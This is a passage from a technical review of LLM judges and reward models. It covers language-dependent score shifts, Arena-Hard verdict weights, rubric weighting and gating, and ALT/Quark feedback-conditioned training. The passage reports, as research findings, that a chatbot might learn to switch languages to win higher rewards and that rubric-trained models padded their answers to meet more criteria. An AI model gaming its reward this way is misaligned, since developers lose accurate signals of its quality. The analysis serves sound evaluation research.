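| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.18 |

M-Prometheus is the only one of the four judges trained specifically to evaluate answers in many languages. It has the smallest gap between Hindi and English scores, but it scores Hebrew answers lower than English ones. The choice of judge also affects scores more than the language does. In English alone, Aya's average is almost a point higher than Qwen's.

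The reward models gave English the lowest average score and Greek the highest. Languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.81). Exceptions include Indonesian, which scored as low as Chinese.

Most of the variation between individual scores still comes from the answers. The study's significance tests imply that language accounts for at most 2 percent of the variation for seven of the eight models, and about 6.5 percent for the reward model Skywork-LLaMA. But a shift in one direction across a whole language remains even in a large dataset, where differences between answers partly average out.

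### Right order, wrong level

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Adding a constant to all of one language's scores changes neither this accuracy nor the Bradley–Terry loss, because the reward gap between two answers in that language stays the same. Training on pairs within each language therefore doesn't keep one language's scores level with another's.

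On safety questions, Skywork-LLaMA ranked 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With one cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23 percent of answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. One question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", for which the good answer challenges the premise and the bad one accepts it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the bad answer −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. The English and Ukrainian texts say the same thing, yet if two answers to one prompt differed by that much, the higher-scoring one would be almost certain to be preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

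Zhou and colleagues set the cut-offs at the median score. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 20 points for reasoning to 43 for Chat-Hard. Even where pairwise accuracy was above 95 percent, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

The paper somewhat overstates how accurately the models ranked pairs of answers. With ties counted as correct, only one of the eight averaged above 90 percent, and the others averaged between 80 and 89. One reward model ranked 97 percent of English chat pairs correctly but only 56 percent of Hebrew ones. Pairwise accuracy therefore reveals some language problems, but not a shift that changes both answers' scores equally.

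### When a shift cancels out

A constant shift in one language's scores cancels out whenever training compares two answers in that language. This applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, DPO and margins based on score differences, and to reinforcement learning if the algorithm measures each answer only against other answers to the same prompt in the same language. The shift remains if a developer filters answers with one cut-off for all languages, averages scores across languages or trains a model to predict the scores directly.

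A scale with a maximum can also stop the shift from cancelling, because it compresses scores near the top. Suppose a bad answer deserves a 4 and a good one a 5, the maximum, and the judge adds a point in Ukrainian. Both now get a 5, and the preference disappears. This is a risk with Aya, which gave bad chat answers in Ukrainian an average of 4.74.

Reward scores also vary more in some languages than in others. Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If reward gaps shrink in the same proportion, which the study didn't test, an English gap of 3 becomes a Persian gap of 2.4, and the Bradley–Terry probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Anyone using these gaps as margins would then rank the Persian answers correctly but underrate the strength of the preferences.

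When the two answers are in different languages, the shift may not cancel. The Cambridge researchers warn that a chatbot might learn to earn higher rewards by switching to another language. That could happen, but in the evidence from mixed pairs, judges mostly favour English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favour the English answer. When it was in the other language, Aya still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language. So a judge that scores Hindi answers generously on their own may still prefer an English answer when it sees both.

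### Why bad answers score higher

Translated labels can't explain the Cambridge results. The reward models received no instructions, yet their scores still shifted. The judges' prompt requested a number from 1 to 5 but didn't define the numbers, so it had no labels such as "good" or "excellent" to mistranslate.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability the underlying language model assigned to each answer, summing the improbability of its tokens (the chunks into which a model cuts text). Languages with higher totals got higher reward scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when the values were averaged over all the models, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual reward models.

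With one Llama-based model, total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but surprise per token was nearly the same (34.0 and 33.5). The total was therefore higher mostly because the model cuts Hebrew into more tokens. The researchers reasonably argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide real difficulty. But both per-token figures are implausibly high for ordinary text. Guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8, so there may be an error in the calculation.

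A test that doesn't use token probabilities gives better evidence. The researchers sampled five written judgments of each answer from two of the judges and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages whose judgments differed more got higher scores (correlations of 0.68 and 0.65), but the correlation was weak for individual answers (0.19 and 0.24).

Uncertainty, which the researchers measured as total surprise, doesn't fully explain the score differences between languages. Once they had accounted for it, knowing the language still improved the prediction of scores in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task. More surprising answers also didn't consistently score higher within a language. On Chat-Hard, one reward model gave them higher scores in all 23 languages and another gave them lower scores in all 23. Longer answers have more total surprise, so this may partly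 reflect a difference in how the models score longer answers.

A simpler explanation is that a model that reads Hindi less well misses more of the flaws in a bad Hindi answer. It would then score bad answers too high and good ones too low, so its scores would be closer together rather than higher overall. The narrower spread of scores in Persian, Turkish and Hindi fits this explanation, as does the finding by Gureja and colleagues that the accuracy of trained reward models fell by more than 8 percent on average outside English.

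Good answers don't seem to get the same bonus. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, mostly for answers written by people. Average scores for English and for low-resource languages (those with little training text) were almost equal when the instructions were in English and a set of machine translations of uneven quality was left out. But many scores were close to the maximum, which would hide a bonus. Several earlier studies cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* found lower scores for low-resource languages. Scoring the good answers in the Cambridge dataset as well would show whether their scores rise like those of the bad answers or fall.

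Newer models make fewer of these errors. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, asked three models whether proposed answers to exam questions were correct. GPT-6.1's verdicts matched its English verdicts 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for Jev, a cheaper model that outputs only decision probabilities. In low-resource languages, 8.3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed from a correct rejection in English to a wrong acceptance, and only about 2 percent from a correct acceptance to a wrong rejection. Poor comprehension alone should produce the two errors more evenly, so Jev also seems biased towards accepting answers. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite error, which suggests that leniency in unfamiliar languages is common but not universal.

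### Translating the instructions

The Cambridge study changed the language of the judges' instructions and the answers together, so it can't separate their effects. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared English instructions, criteria and score definitions with translated ones. The table shows how much translation changed the average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Language of the answers | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
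|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| All 19 languages compared | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Many of these changes are larger than the range of average scores in the Cambridge study, but they have no common direction, so a developer can't predict from one judge how a translated prompt will affect another judge.

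The translated prompts also differed in form from the English prompt, which asked the judge to score several criteria before giving an overall score. The sample Catalan prompt asked only for the overall score and labelled the ends of the scale "very bad" and "excellent" in Catalan. The large effect on Gemma may have little to do with language, because its scores were unusually low with the plain English prompt but similar to the other judges' scores with every other style of prompt. Native speakers checked only some of the translations.

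Translating the instructions seems to have made Aya a worse judge as well as a stricter one. On machine translations involving African languages, its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.22 with translated instructions and 0.33 with English instructions that named the language of the answer. Gemma's correlation was slightly higher with translated instructions (0.46) than with the English ones (0.41).

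Liu, Fan and Fu ran a better-controlled test with the judge Jev, translating the instructions while keeping the standards the same. On one task, whose rubric had levels from "major failure" to "excellent", translation raised agreement with human ratings only from 30.8 to 31.3 out of a perfect 100, and lowered accuracy in choosing the better of two answers only from 67.4 to 67.0 percent. Verbal labels therefore seem to work about as well in translation with this judge, though the test could have missed a small shift in its average ratings.

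Mismatched languages can also affect scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports informal checks on health questions in which Spanish answers got higher grades after the researchers translated the English rubrics into Spanish. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that switching languages reversed 10 to 14 percent of a judge's verdicts, enough to reorder chatbots with similar scores. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of a scale's number range also depends on the prompt's language, with Korean instructions making GPT-5-mini's scores for English answers less stable.

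### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is to subtract from each score its language's average deviation from the overall mean. If Hindi scores average 0.5 above that mean, the developer subtracts 0.5 from each of them or, equivalently, raises the Hindi cut-off by 0.5. In the Cambridge data, this reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The paper also reports that the correction removed all differences between language averages, which it does by construction.

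With only 100 answers per language and task, some of the remaining gap is probably due to chance. The rest comes from differences in the spread of scores and from individual answers that a model scores differently depending on the language. These answer-specific differences account for about 19 percent of the variation left after the correction, and adjusting each language by a single number cannot remove them.

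Separate cut-offs for each language also require software to identify the language, and this software is unreliable when a text mixes two. The Cambridge team tested this with text that combined English and Hindi. English scores are generally lower, so the English cut-off is lower. As a result, text that the software mislabelled as English passed 75 percent of the time instead of the intended 50.

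Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a method for panels of several judges that needs no human ratings. It targets differences that are specific to one judge in one language, which can be huge. On software tasks scored out of 100, GPT-4o's scores for the same work were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's with English prompts and 11 points lower with Spanish ones. The method, called *double centring*, calculates a correction for each judge in each language:

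correction = judge's average in that language − judge's overall average − language's average over all judges + grand average

Suppose judge X averages 3.0 in English and 4.0 in Hindi on the same answers, while judge Y averages 3.0 and 3.4. The correction for X in Hindi is 4.0 − 3.5 − 3.7 + 3.35 = 0.15. Subtracting all four corrections gives averages of 3.15 in English and 3.85 in Hindi for X, and 2.85 and 3.55 for Y. Both judges now score Hindi 0.7 higher than English. The method equalises their Hindi bonuses but doesn't remove the bonus they share, a limitation Mahmood and colleagues state clearly. It would therefore do little to correct the shift in the main Cambridge finding, that most models shift in the same direction.

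They also report that the method raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences on M-RewardBench from 68.7 to 76.6 percent. The correction itself seems unlikely to have caused this gain, because the corrections for any one language add up to zero across the judges (0.15 and −0.15 for Hindi in the example) and so can't change the panel's average. Ties counted as disagreements, so rounding errors that broke ties may account for some of the gain.

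Removing a shared shift requires a reference point outside the panel, such as human ratings. A set of translated answers can also work if the translations are as good as the originals.

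## Verdict words counted as points in Arena-Hard and grading rubrics

Arena-Hard ranks chatbots by having a judge model compare their answers with those of a fixed baseline model. For each comparison, the judge gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Arena-Hard counts "significantly better" as three wins, "slightly better" as one, and a tie as half a win. The developers chose these numbers by hand, as with Llama 2's margins for human labels.

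Suppose a chatbot wins ten comparisons slightly and loses four significantly. Each significant loss counts as three wins for the baseline, so the chatbot has 10 wins to the baseline's 12. It loses with a score of 45.5 percent, even though the judge preferred its answers in 10 of 14 cases. If a significant verdict counted only twice as much as a slight one, the chatbot would win by 10 to 8. We can't tell from the verdicts which result is right, because they don't specify how much stronger a significant preference is than a slight one.

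The three-wins rule gives decisive comparisons more weight, as NVIDIA's scaled loss does, but it doesn't measure how much better a chatbot is. A chatbot scores 100 percent whether it wins every comparison slightly or significantly.

### Running the same judge twice

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how stable these verdicts are. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini against answers by o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts about programming and mathematics. Yorke kept the prompts and answers fixed and set the judge's randomness to zero. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts on a scale from −2 to 2. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss, and an average of exactly 0 as a tie.

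Three runs with identical instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2 percent of prompts changed outcome between runs. The overall score changed little because these changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Only about 2 percent of prompts switched between a win and a loss, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

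Stronger verdicts were more stable. The outcome changed in 43.4 percent of cases when the average verdict was 0, in 33.8 percent when it was 0.5 in either direction, in 17.6 percent at 1, and in about 5 percent at 1.5 or 2. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since an average of 2 must change more to reach zero. Still, a developer can trust a "significantly better" that the judge gives in both orders far more than a single "slightly better".

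The overall rate of 21.2 percent is probably high for a judge model, because Yorke deliberately chose two chatbots of nearly equal quality, which produces many close comparisons, and because each outcome depends on two verdicts. Yorke cites a 2026 experiment by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari in which four judges, each run ten times, changed between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of their verdicts.

### Asking for the label alone

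In another version of the experiment, the judge had to give its verdict without any reasoning. Ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. But the shorter prompt also left out the instructions for the judge to write its own answer first, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. Any of these changes could have produced more ties.

A second pair of prompts, which told the judge to put accuracy first, allows a cleaner comparison because the label-only version dropped only the request for analysis and one other sentence. Ties rose even more, from 21.1 to 52.7 percent, so the missing reasoning probably explains much of the increase.

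The tie rates don't show whether the additional ties come from answers the judge found equally good or from position bias. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, its verdicts in the two orders are 1 and −1, which average 0 and count as a tie. A judge that can't reason about the answers may well rely more on their position.

The label-only verdicts were also more repeatable, with only 5.6 percent of outcomes changing on a rerun. This isn't evidence of better judgment, since a judge that always chose the first answer would produce the same ties every time.

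Yorke's scores treat the steps between the five verdicts as equal, and Arena-Hard's three-wins rule led to the same conclusions. This agreement makes the experiment's comparisons more credible, but it doesn't show that either set of numbers matches what the verdict words mean. The choice of scores matters most when a chatbot is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse, as in the example with ten slight wins. The experiment covered only one pair of chatbots.

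### What unstable verdicts do to preference labels

A developer could use the verdicts to label answers "chosen" or "rejected" and train a reward model on the resulting pairs. Yorke warns that unstable verdicts could matter here but didn't train a model to test this. Few labels would reverse between runs, so instability would mainly affect which pairs enter the training data. If the developer drops ties, 500 prompts yield roughly 410 pairs with the standard instructions and 280 with the label-only ones. Rerunning the same instructions would also add some close pairs and remove others.

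The labels also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3 percent of outcomes. A developer who checked only the score would conclude that the two judges were interchangeable.

Even a strong verdict can be wrong. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the prompt, while o3-mini's passed them all. The judge still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in May, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the test in August. A loss function that gave strong verdicts triple weight would have tripled the harm from this error, though a single case does not show how often such errors happen.

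Developers could run the judge several times and use the share of wins as a soft label. A pair that GPT-4.1 mini wins in every run would then count as a stronger preference than one it wins in two runs out of three, whatever words the judge used. This resembles the signal that worked best on MultiPref, where agreement between annotators helped training more than their strength labels did. Repeated runs would cost more and couldn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

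### What "important" is worth in three rubrics

Rubrics often use words to rate the importance of each criterion instead of the quality of the whole answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on such rubrics. For each question, another model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeled each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall" (a common mistake), and gave it a number. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had legal and financial experts write criteria for testing chatbots. The experts first picked an importance label for each criterion, then a whole number from that label's range.

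*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, which grades each spreadsheet on 105 to 126 criteria, each assigned one of four levels of importance. The last column of the table shows how many "important" criteria it takes to outweigh one criterion with the top label.

| Rubric | Top label | Weight of "important" | Share of highest weight | Number needed |
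|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | essential, 5 | 3–4 | 60–80% | 2 |
| PRBench | critically important, 8–10 | 4–7 | 40–70% | 2 or 3 |
| MBABench-2.0 | ultra important, 12 | 2 | 17% | 7 |

Part of the difference comes from the neighbouring labels. "Important" is the second-highest level in Rubrics as Rewards and PRBench but the third-highest in MBABench-2.0, where it sits below "highly important". "Highly important" has a weight of 5, or 42 percent of the top weight, which is close to the lower end of PRBench's range for "important".

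The written definitions also differ, so the same label can shift in meaning from one rubric to another. Rubrics as Rewards reserves "important" for criteria that strongly affect quality, while PRBench uses it for those that improve an answer but aren't needed to make it acceptable. Poeltl and colleagues deliberately made their scale steep because failing an "ultra important" criterion generally makes a spreadsheet much less usable. A developer who pooled criteria from the three rubrics by label alone would treat very different degrees of importance as the same.

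In MBABench-2.0, later adjustments to the weights can even reverse the order of the labels. The benchmark reduces the weight of criteria that an AI system can largely meet by keeping what was already in the input file, then rescales the weights within each of 12 categories. In the assumptions category, each "important" criterion gets 0.41 percent of the total score and each "not absolutely crucial" one gets 0.59 percent. Each adjustment may be justified, but the labels no longer show which criterion counts for more.

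### The weights that Rubrics as Rewards used

For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers in their rubrics with fixed weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". The weights for "important" and "optional" are the midpoints of the original ranges, 3.5 and 1.5, divided by 5. Pitfalls became much more influential, since their original weights were only −1 or −2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was:

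reward = weights of criteria met / weights of all criteria

In another version, the judge saw all the criteria with their labels and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The judge decided how much each criterion mattered, so nobody had to assign numbers to the labels. This version gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. But the two versions also differ in whether the judge checks the criteria separately or reads them together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

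The paper didn't compare the weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 with other numbers either. The closest test removed the importance labels from the rubrics. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a model trained without the labels scored 38.8 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for one trained with the full rubrics. A model trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9 percent. The extra criteria seem to have helped, but there is no sign that the labels did. A judge may be able to tell from the criterion itself that a safe dose matters more than a neat layout. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars.

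Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a cause. The researchers say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit. But one pitfall in their sample medical rubric reads "Does not mention the risks", and a judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

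### How minor criteria outweigh an essential one

That sample rubric grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and the pitfall about risks. If the pitfall is scored as credit for mentioning the risks, the training weights add up to 5.3.

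Suppose a short answer uses the right formula and recommends the right dose but meets no other criterion. It scores 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. A longer answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81, so training would strongly favour it. Yet the instructions for writing the rubric include this rule for essential facts: "if missing, the response is invalid". A weighted sum can't implement that rule, because an answer that fails an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share of the total, which is 19 percent here.

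Steeper weights help in this case. If each essential criterion counted 12, the important ones and the pitfall 2 each, and the optional one 1, the short answer would win by 0.73 to 0.64. But a sum with any finite weights has the same weakness, since enough minor criteria will always outweigh one essential criterion:

number of minor criteria × weight of each > weight of the essential criterion

Long rubrics need steeper weights than short ones. In the medical dataset from Gunjal and colleagues, 31 percent of the criteria are essential, and they carry about 42 percent of the total weight in training. An answer to a typical question could fail every essential criterion and still earn more than half of the reward.

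### Giving zero reward when an essential criterion fails

A gate solves this problem directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics whose criteria are either "essential" or "additional". They calculate a weighted sum as usual but replace it with zero if the answer scores below half on any essential criterion, or gets only partial credit on two or more. In the bicarbonate example, the long answer's reward would fall from 0.81 to 0, while the short answer's would stay at 0.38.

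The original model averaged 73.5 on 15 visual benchmarks. The next table compares ordinary training, which rewards only a correct final answer, with the full rubric method on three sets of training data.

| Training data | Final answer only | Full rubric method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

How much the gate contributed is unclear. The full method also used software to check some criteria, hid the correct values from the model that extracted answers, and spread out scores that were too close together. The main experiments didn't compare the gate with an ordinary weighted sum.

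Gates have drawbacks too. The training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so if every answer fails an essential criterion, they all get zero and the model learns nothing about which came closest. Gates also make the judge's errors more harmful, because a mistake on an essential criterion can wipe out the reward for an otherwise good answer. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained scored 95.0 percent of criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3 percent of answers.

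MBABench-2.0 shows how quickly such errors add up. Its judge wrongly reports a violation for 1.82 percent of the criteria that a spreadsheet actually meets. If these errors are independent, a perfect spreadsheet judged on 109 criteria would avoid a false violation only about 14 percent of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow one violation at the "ultra important" level, two at "highly important", three at "important" and two at the lowest level. This raises a perfect spreadsheet's chance of passing to 94.6 percent. The final calculations must always be right, and they are checked by fixed rules instead of the judge.

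They also report an ordinary weighted score. Returning the input file unchanged would generally earn around 50 percent on it, because many criteria concern structure and formatting that the file already has. Under the stricter rule, even the best AI system passed only 16 percent of the tasks.

### Estimating weights for each prompt

The importance of a criterion can also depend on the prompt. A heading may matter in a formal report but hardly at all in a one-line answer. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare the criteria for each prompt two at a time and judge which matters more. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a judgment counts only if it is the same both times. This is similar to asking raters which of two preferences is stronger instead of asking them to label each one.

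To turn the comparisons into weights, the researchers assume that a more important criterion should have α times the weight of a less important one. They put these ratios in a table and calculate its principal eigenvector, which gives the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons are too inconsistent (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the model reviews them once, and the researchers keep the original or revised set, whichever is more consistent.

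In one of their examples, the question is what the capital of France is. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing beats a plain "Paris" by two criteria to one. If the model instead rates correctness as more important than the other two criteria, and rates those two as equal, then with α = 3 correctness gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, so the right answer wins 0.6 to 0.4.

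The method still depends on a number that somebody chose. If one criterion beats n others that tie with each other, its weight is:

weight = α / (α + n)

With α = 3 and seven minor criteria, correctness would have a weight of only 0.3, and the wrong answer could win again. The comparisons rank the criteria better, but they don't measure how much more important one is than another.

Yang and colleagues tested their weights on six benchmarks of paired answers. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer a higher score. All the methods used the same criteria and the same judgments of whether each answer met them. For "direct numbers", a language model assigned a weight to each criterion. For "importance labels", the weights came from the method in Rubrics as Rewards.

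| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct numbers | Importance labels | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

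Estimated weights did best on every benchmark, with an average gain of 2.6 percentage points over equal weights. The paper's headline figure of 5.79 percent is the largest relative improvement, equivalent to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose α and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which gave the method an advantage it might not have on new data.

Importance labels gained 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 for direct numbers. A language model may therefore be better at sorting criteria into a few named levels than at giving each one an exact weight. This is some of the best evidence that importance labels can be useful. Removing them did no harm in the HealthBench test, but the model in that test also trained on the rewards, so the two results don't directly conflict.

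The estimated weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with each reward and tested them on Arena-Hard. Using the estimated weights instead of equal weights raised the models' win rates from 27.6 to 31.7 percent, from 56.2 to 59.8 percent and from 74.5 to 76.5 percent. These gains are larger than the one-point change Yorke saw when rerunning a judge, though repeated training runs could vary more than repeated judging does. The training experiments didn't include the weights from Rubrics as Rewards.

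### Padding that no criterion mentions

Better weights can't penalise a fault that isn't in the rubric. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with the usual weighted reward. Its answers became almost four times as long as the original model's, and a separate judge preferred them only 3.1 percent of the time. They met more criteria but also contained more unnecessary and incorrect statements.

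Increasing the weights of criteria about things to avoid left the answers about as long and raised their win rate only to 8.5 percent. The researchers then changed the reward to include the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. Answers became less than half as long as with the usual reward, and the win rate rose to 68.0 percent.

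## Training on words made from reward scores in ALT

ALT, short for "alignment with textual feedback", turns a reward model's scores into words and gives the words to a language model. Developers usually do the reverse, turning words into numbers before they train on them. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used ALT's feedback-conditioned training to improve a model's summaries of Reddit posts.

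In each of ten training rounds, the language model writes 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, and a reward model scores them. Software ranks each post's summaries by score and labels the fifths, from best to worst, "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". The language model trains on two summaries from each fifth, with the label placed in front of the post, so it learns what a "Horrible" summary looks like as well as an "Excellent" one. From the second round on, it writes its summaries with "Excellent" in front of the post, and developers use the same word after training.

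The loss has three parts:

loss = −log P(answer | prompt, label) + β × distance from the original model − α × entropy

The first part of the loss falls as the model, given a label, assigns more probability to the answer it saw with that label. The second, a KL divergence, keeps the model close to its starting point, and the third encourages varied answers. For summaries, the researchers dropped the second part because it had little effect.

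This loss does not include the score. A summary that scored 4.9 counts the same as one that scored 4.1 if both are "Excellent". The loss also doesn't include the order of the labels, so any information that "Good" lies between "Excellent" and "Mediocre" has to come from the answers or from the model's earlier training on those words.

Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained model would do when asked for an "Excellent" summary:

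P(answer | prompt, "Excellent") = P(answer | prompt) × P("Excellent" | prompt, answer) / P("Excellent" | prompt)

One answer in five is "Excellent", so the last term is 0.2. Every answer in the top fifth becomes five times as likely, and every other answer drops to probability zero. A second perfect round would keep the best fifth of those, or the top 4 percent of the original answers. Real training achieves much less than this, but the rule explains how a method without any reward in its loss can still raise rewards.

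### What the five words leave out

ALT forms the fifths separately for each post, so very different sets of scores produce the same labels. The table shows invented scores for five summaries of each of three posts.

| Label | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3.09 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Good | 3.07 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mediocre | 3.05 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Bad | 3.03 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Horrible | 3.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

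The summaries of the first post are nearly identical in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52 percent of people would prefer the "Excellent" one to the "Horrible" one, compared with 98 percent for the second post. Moving from an average summary to one in the top fifth gains 0.04 points for the first post if its scores are spread evenly from 3.0 to 3.1, and 2 points for the second if its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 5. Both posts supply ten training examples with the same labels, so the labels don't reflect that the choice matters fifty times as much for the second post.

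The third post shows compression within a prompt. Only one summary is any good, but the labels suggest that the "Good" one comes close.

Some methods that keep the numbers also lose part of this information. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average score for the prompt from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the first two posts the same values, from −1.41 to 1.41. The third post's best summary gets 2.00, and the rest get between −0.60 and −0.40. So GRPO also removes the difference between the first two posts, but it preserves the uneven spacing in the third.

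Ranking has advantages too. It uses only the order of the scores, so the reward model doesn't have to space them correctly. A constant bonus for answers in one language also cancels out.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ranking summaries separately for each post was crucial when they trained their comparison model for summaries. A likely reason is that some posts are easier to summarise than others. If one ranking covered all the posts, all 96 summaries of an easy post might be labelled "Excellent" and all 96 of a hard one "Bad". The labels would then identify the post, which is already in the model's input, but wouldn't distinguish better summaries of it from worse ones.

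The words also change meaning during training. The 96 summaries in the tenth round come from a better model than those in the first, so a summary labeled "Excellent" at the start might only be "Mediocre" by the end. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have raised their standards over the months, but the standards in ALT are certain to rise if the model improves.

### Known words against new tokens

ALT closely follows an earlier method, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which also sorted answers into fifths by score and trained a model on the answers with a marker for each fifth. The markers were tokens new to the model, so it had to learn from the answers what each one meant.

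Here a fixed rule computes the words from the scores, so the words can't contain more information than the scores. With five equal groups, each label carries at most 2.3 bits of information, whatever the groups are called. Abadal Lloret and colleagues' argument that text is a richer signal than a score therefore can't explain any advantage over Quark. If the words help, it must be because the model learned something about "Excellent" and "Horrible" in its original training.

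In the first test of this, both teams trained GPT-2 Large to continue the beginnings of sentences without toxic language. Google's Perspective API scored how toxic each text was. ALT named the fifths "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic", this time ranking answers to all prompts together. For each test prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations. The table shows the toxicity of the worst one, averaged over prompts, and how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

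| Method | Year of the toxicity ratings | Average worst toxicity | At least one toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark, as published | 2022 | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| Quark, rated again | 2023 | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| ALT | 2023 | 0.082 | 0.4% |

ALT's result is much better than Quark's, but the comparison isn't clean. Google had updated Perspective in the meantime, and the update alone lowered Quark's figure from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT's team rescored the finished Quark model with the new version but didn't retrain it. Quark was therefore trained on the 2022 version and tested on the 2023 one, while ALT was trained and tested on the same version. ALT's loss also includes the entropy term, which Quark's published formula leaves out, though Lu and colleagues mention that it could be added.

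The change of version affects other comparisons too. The headline claim that ALT reduces toxicity by 62 percent relative to PPO compares a 2023 rating with a 2022 one. If the update lowered PPO's rating by the same proportion as Quark's, PPO would score about 0.165 and the reduction would be 50 percent. On prompts from a creative-writing dataset, ALT scored 0.113 and Quark 0.193. The original Quark paper also reports 0.193, so Quark may not have been rated again on those prompts.

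### The fairer test on summaries

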